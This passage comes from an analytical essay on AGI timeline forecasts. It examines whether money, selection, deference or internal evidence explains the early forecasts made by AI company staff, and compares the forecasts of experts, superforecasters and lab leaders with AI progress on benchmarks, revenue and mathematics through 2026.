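| Money | Dates are earliest among people who hold shares or raise funds, seldom move later, and lengthen when people leave |

Money doesn't appear to fully explain short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, and he still expected AGI within a few years. Coxon gave up his equity too. By September 2026, some staff at the leading companies were urging their executives to pause, while Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. Karpathy, however, gave a later date for AGI than his former colleagues after he had left. These are only a few people. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's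 estimate that nearly half the OpenAI staff who once worked on long-term risks had left within several months. Recording their forecasts before and after they left would have been a better test of whether leaving made any difference.

Financial incentives are a more plausible explanation for short timelines among executives than among other forecasters. Independent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when progress looked slower, but in October Elon Musk was still predicting AGI in 2025 or 2026. Executives also have the most to gain from predicting an early date.

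Selection is easiest to demonstrate for the founders. Legg settled on his date for human-level AI about a decade before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI's staff favored a 15-year timeline in a vote held when its best public system was GPT-2. Company staff may also have seen promising results that outsiders hadn't, but there was far less to see in 2020 than there is now. People who joined the labs because they already expected human-level AI soon could still be right.

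Deference is harder to test because people who read the same news also shift their forecasts together. During 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2030 to 2033. In 2026 the *AI 2027* group moved its dates earlier again. These changes fit with the Metaculus forecasters copying the *AI 2027* group, but also with both groups reacting to the same models, which were disappointing at first and then impressive.

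Measuring how much members disagree could distinguish the two. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half the total variation in outside experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The share from disagreement should be much smaller in a group whose members defer to a few people. Nobody has published that figure for an AI company, though the wide spread in OpenAI's early votes is evidence against strong deference there.

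The evidence explanation has become more plausible as the companies' internal systems have become more capable than the ones they sell. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy estimated in October 2026 that only about 5,000 people had access to agents that can do years of expert work in weeks. He estimated that some 20 million people used frontier models professionally and about 6 billion had barely used a language model, and he thought this explained why people have such different opinions of AI. A month later Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely.

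Outsiders' forecasts have also moved closer to those of insiders since 2020. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts brought their date for HLMI forward by 17 years between 2022 and 2024. But the gap remains wide. The median expert on the longitudinal panel expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

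### How the forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared these groups' forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggested that anyone who heard the leaders predict something in six months, and expected it in six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

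Todd's forecasts are a useful check on whether enthusiasm had carried the safety community away. Readers accused him of believing the chief executives' hype in his 2025 article. That August he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of his fellow panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median was $225 billion. He thought this might turn out to be too high, though with the actual figure still within his confidence interval.

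Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best system would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do about 12, so only one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her figure. METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026) decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative.

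Both of them had hedged between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. The faster trend continued, so their forecasts turned out too late. If pressure from colleagues had pushed their forecasts too early, one would expect to see it in these.

Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to an online survey with the results at the end of 2025. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. But many had answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that o3's FrontierMath score of 24% had already beaten the median that earlier respondents forecast for the end of 2025. It also notes that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath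 and had access to most of its problems and answers, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that one test.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics research. Researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though nobody has formally validated the proof. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

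Earlier in 2026, Marcus had quoted the writer Casey Mock as saying that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong "nearly without exception". On benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, the record since 2025 contradicts Mock. But these successes are not independent, because they all benefit from the same run of fast progress. People who always expect AGI soon will look right whenever progress is fast, and they looked wrong after the timelines scare of 2017.

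Insiders have also made predictions that were plainly too early. In late 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In September 2026, Legg still thought it premature to say that even AGI had arrived. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. That September, he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but not everywhere. Todd adds that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment.

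Amodei's larger forecast, that AI will be better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, could still come true until the end of 2027. Anthropic's official forecast is for early 2027 and requires AI with the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, so solving open problems in mathematics would not be enough. The prediction that half of OpenAI's staff made in 2020 runs until about 2035.
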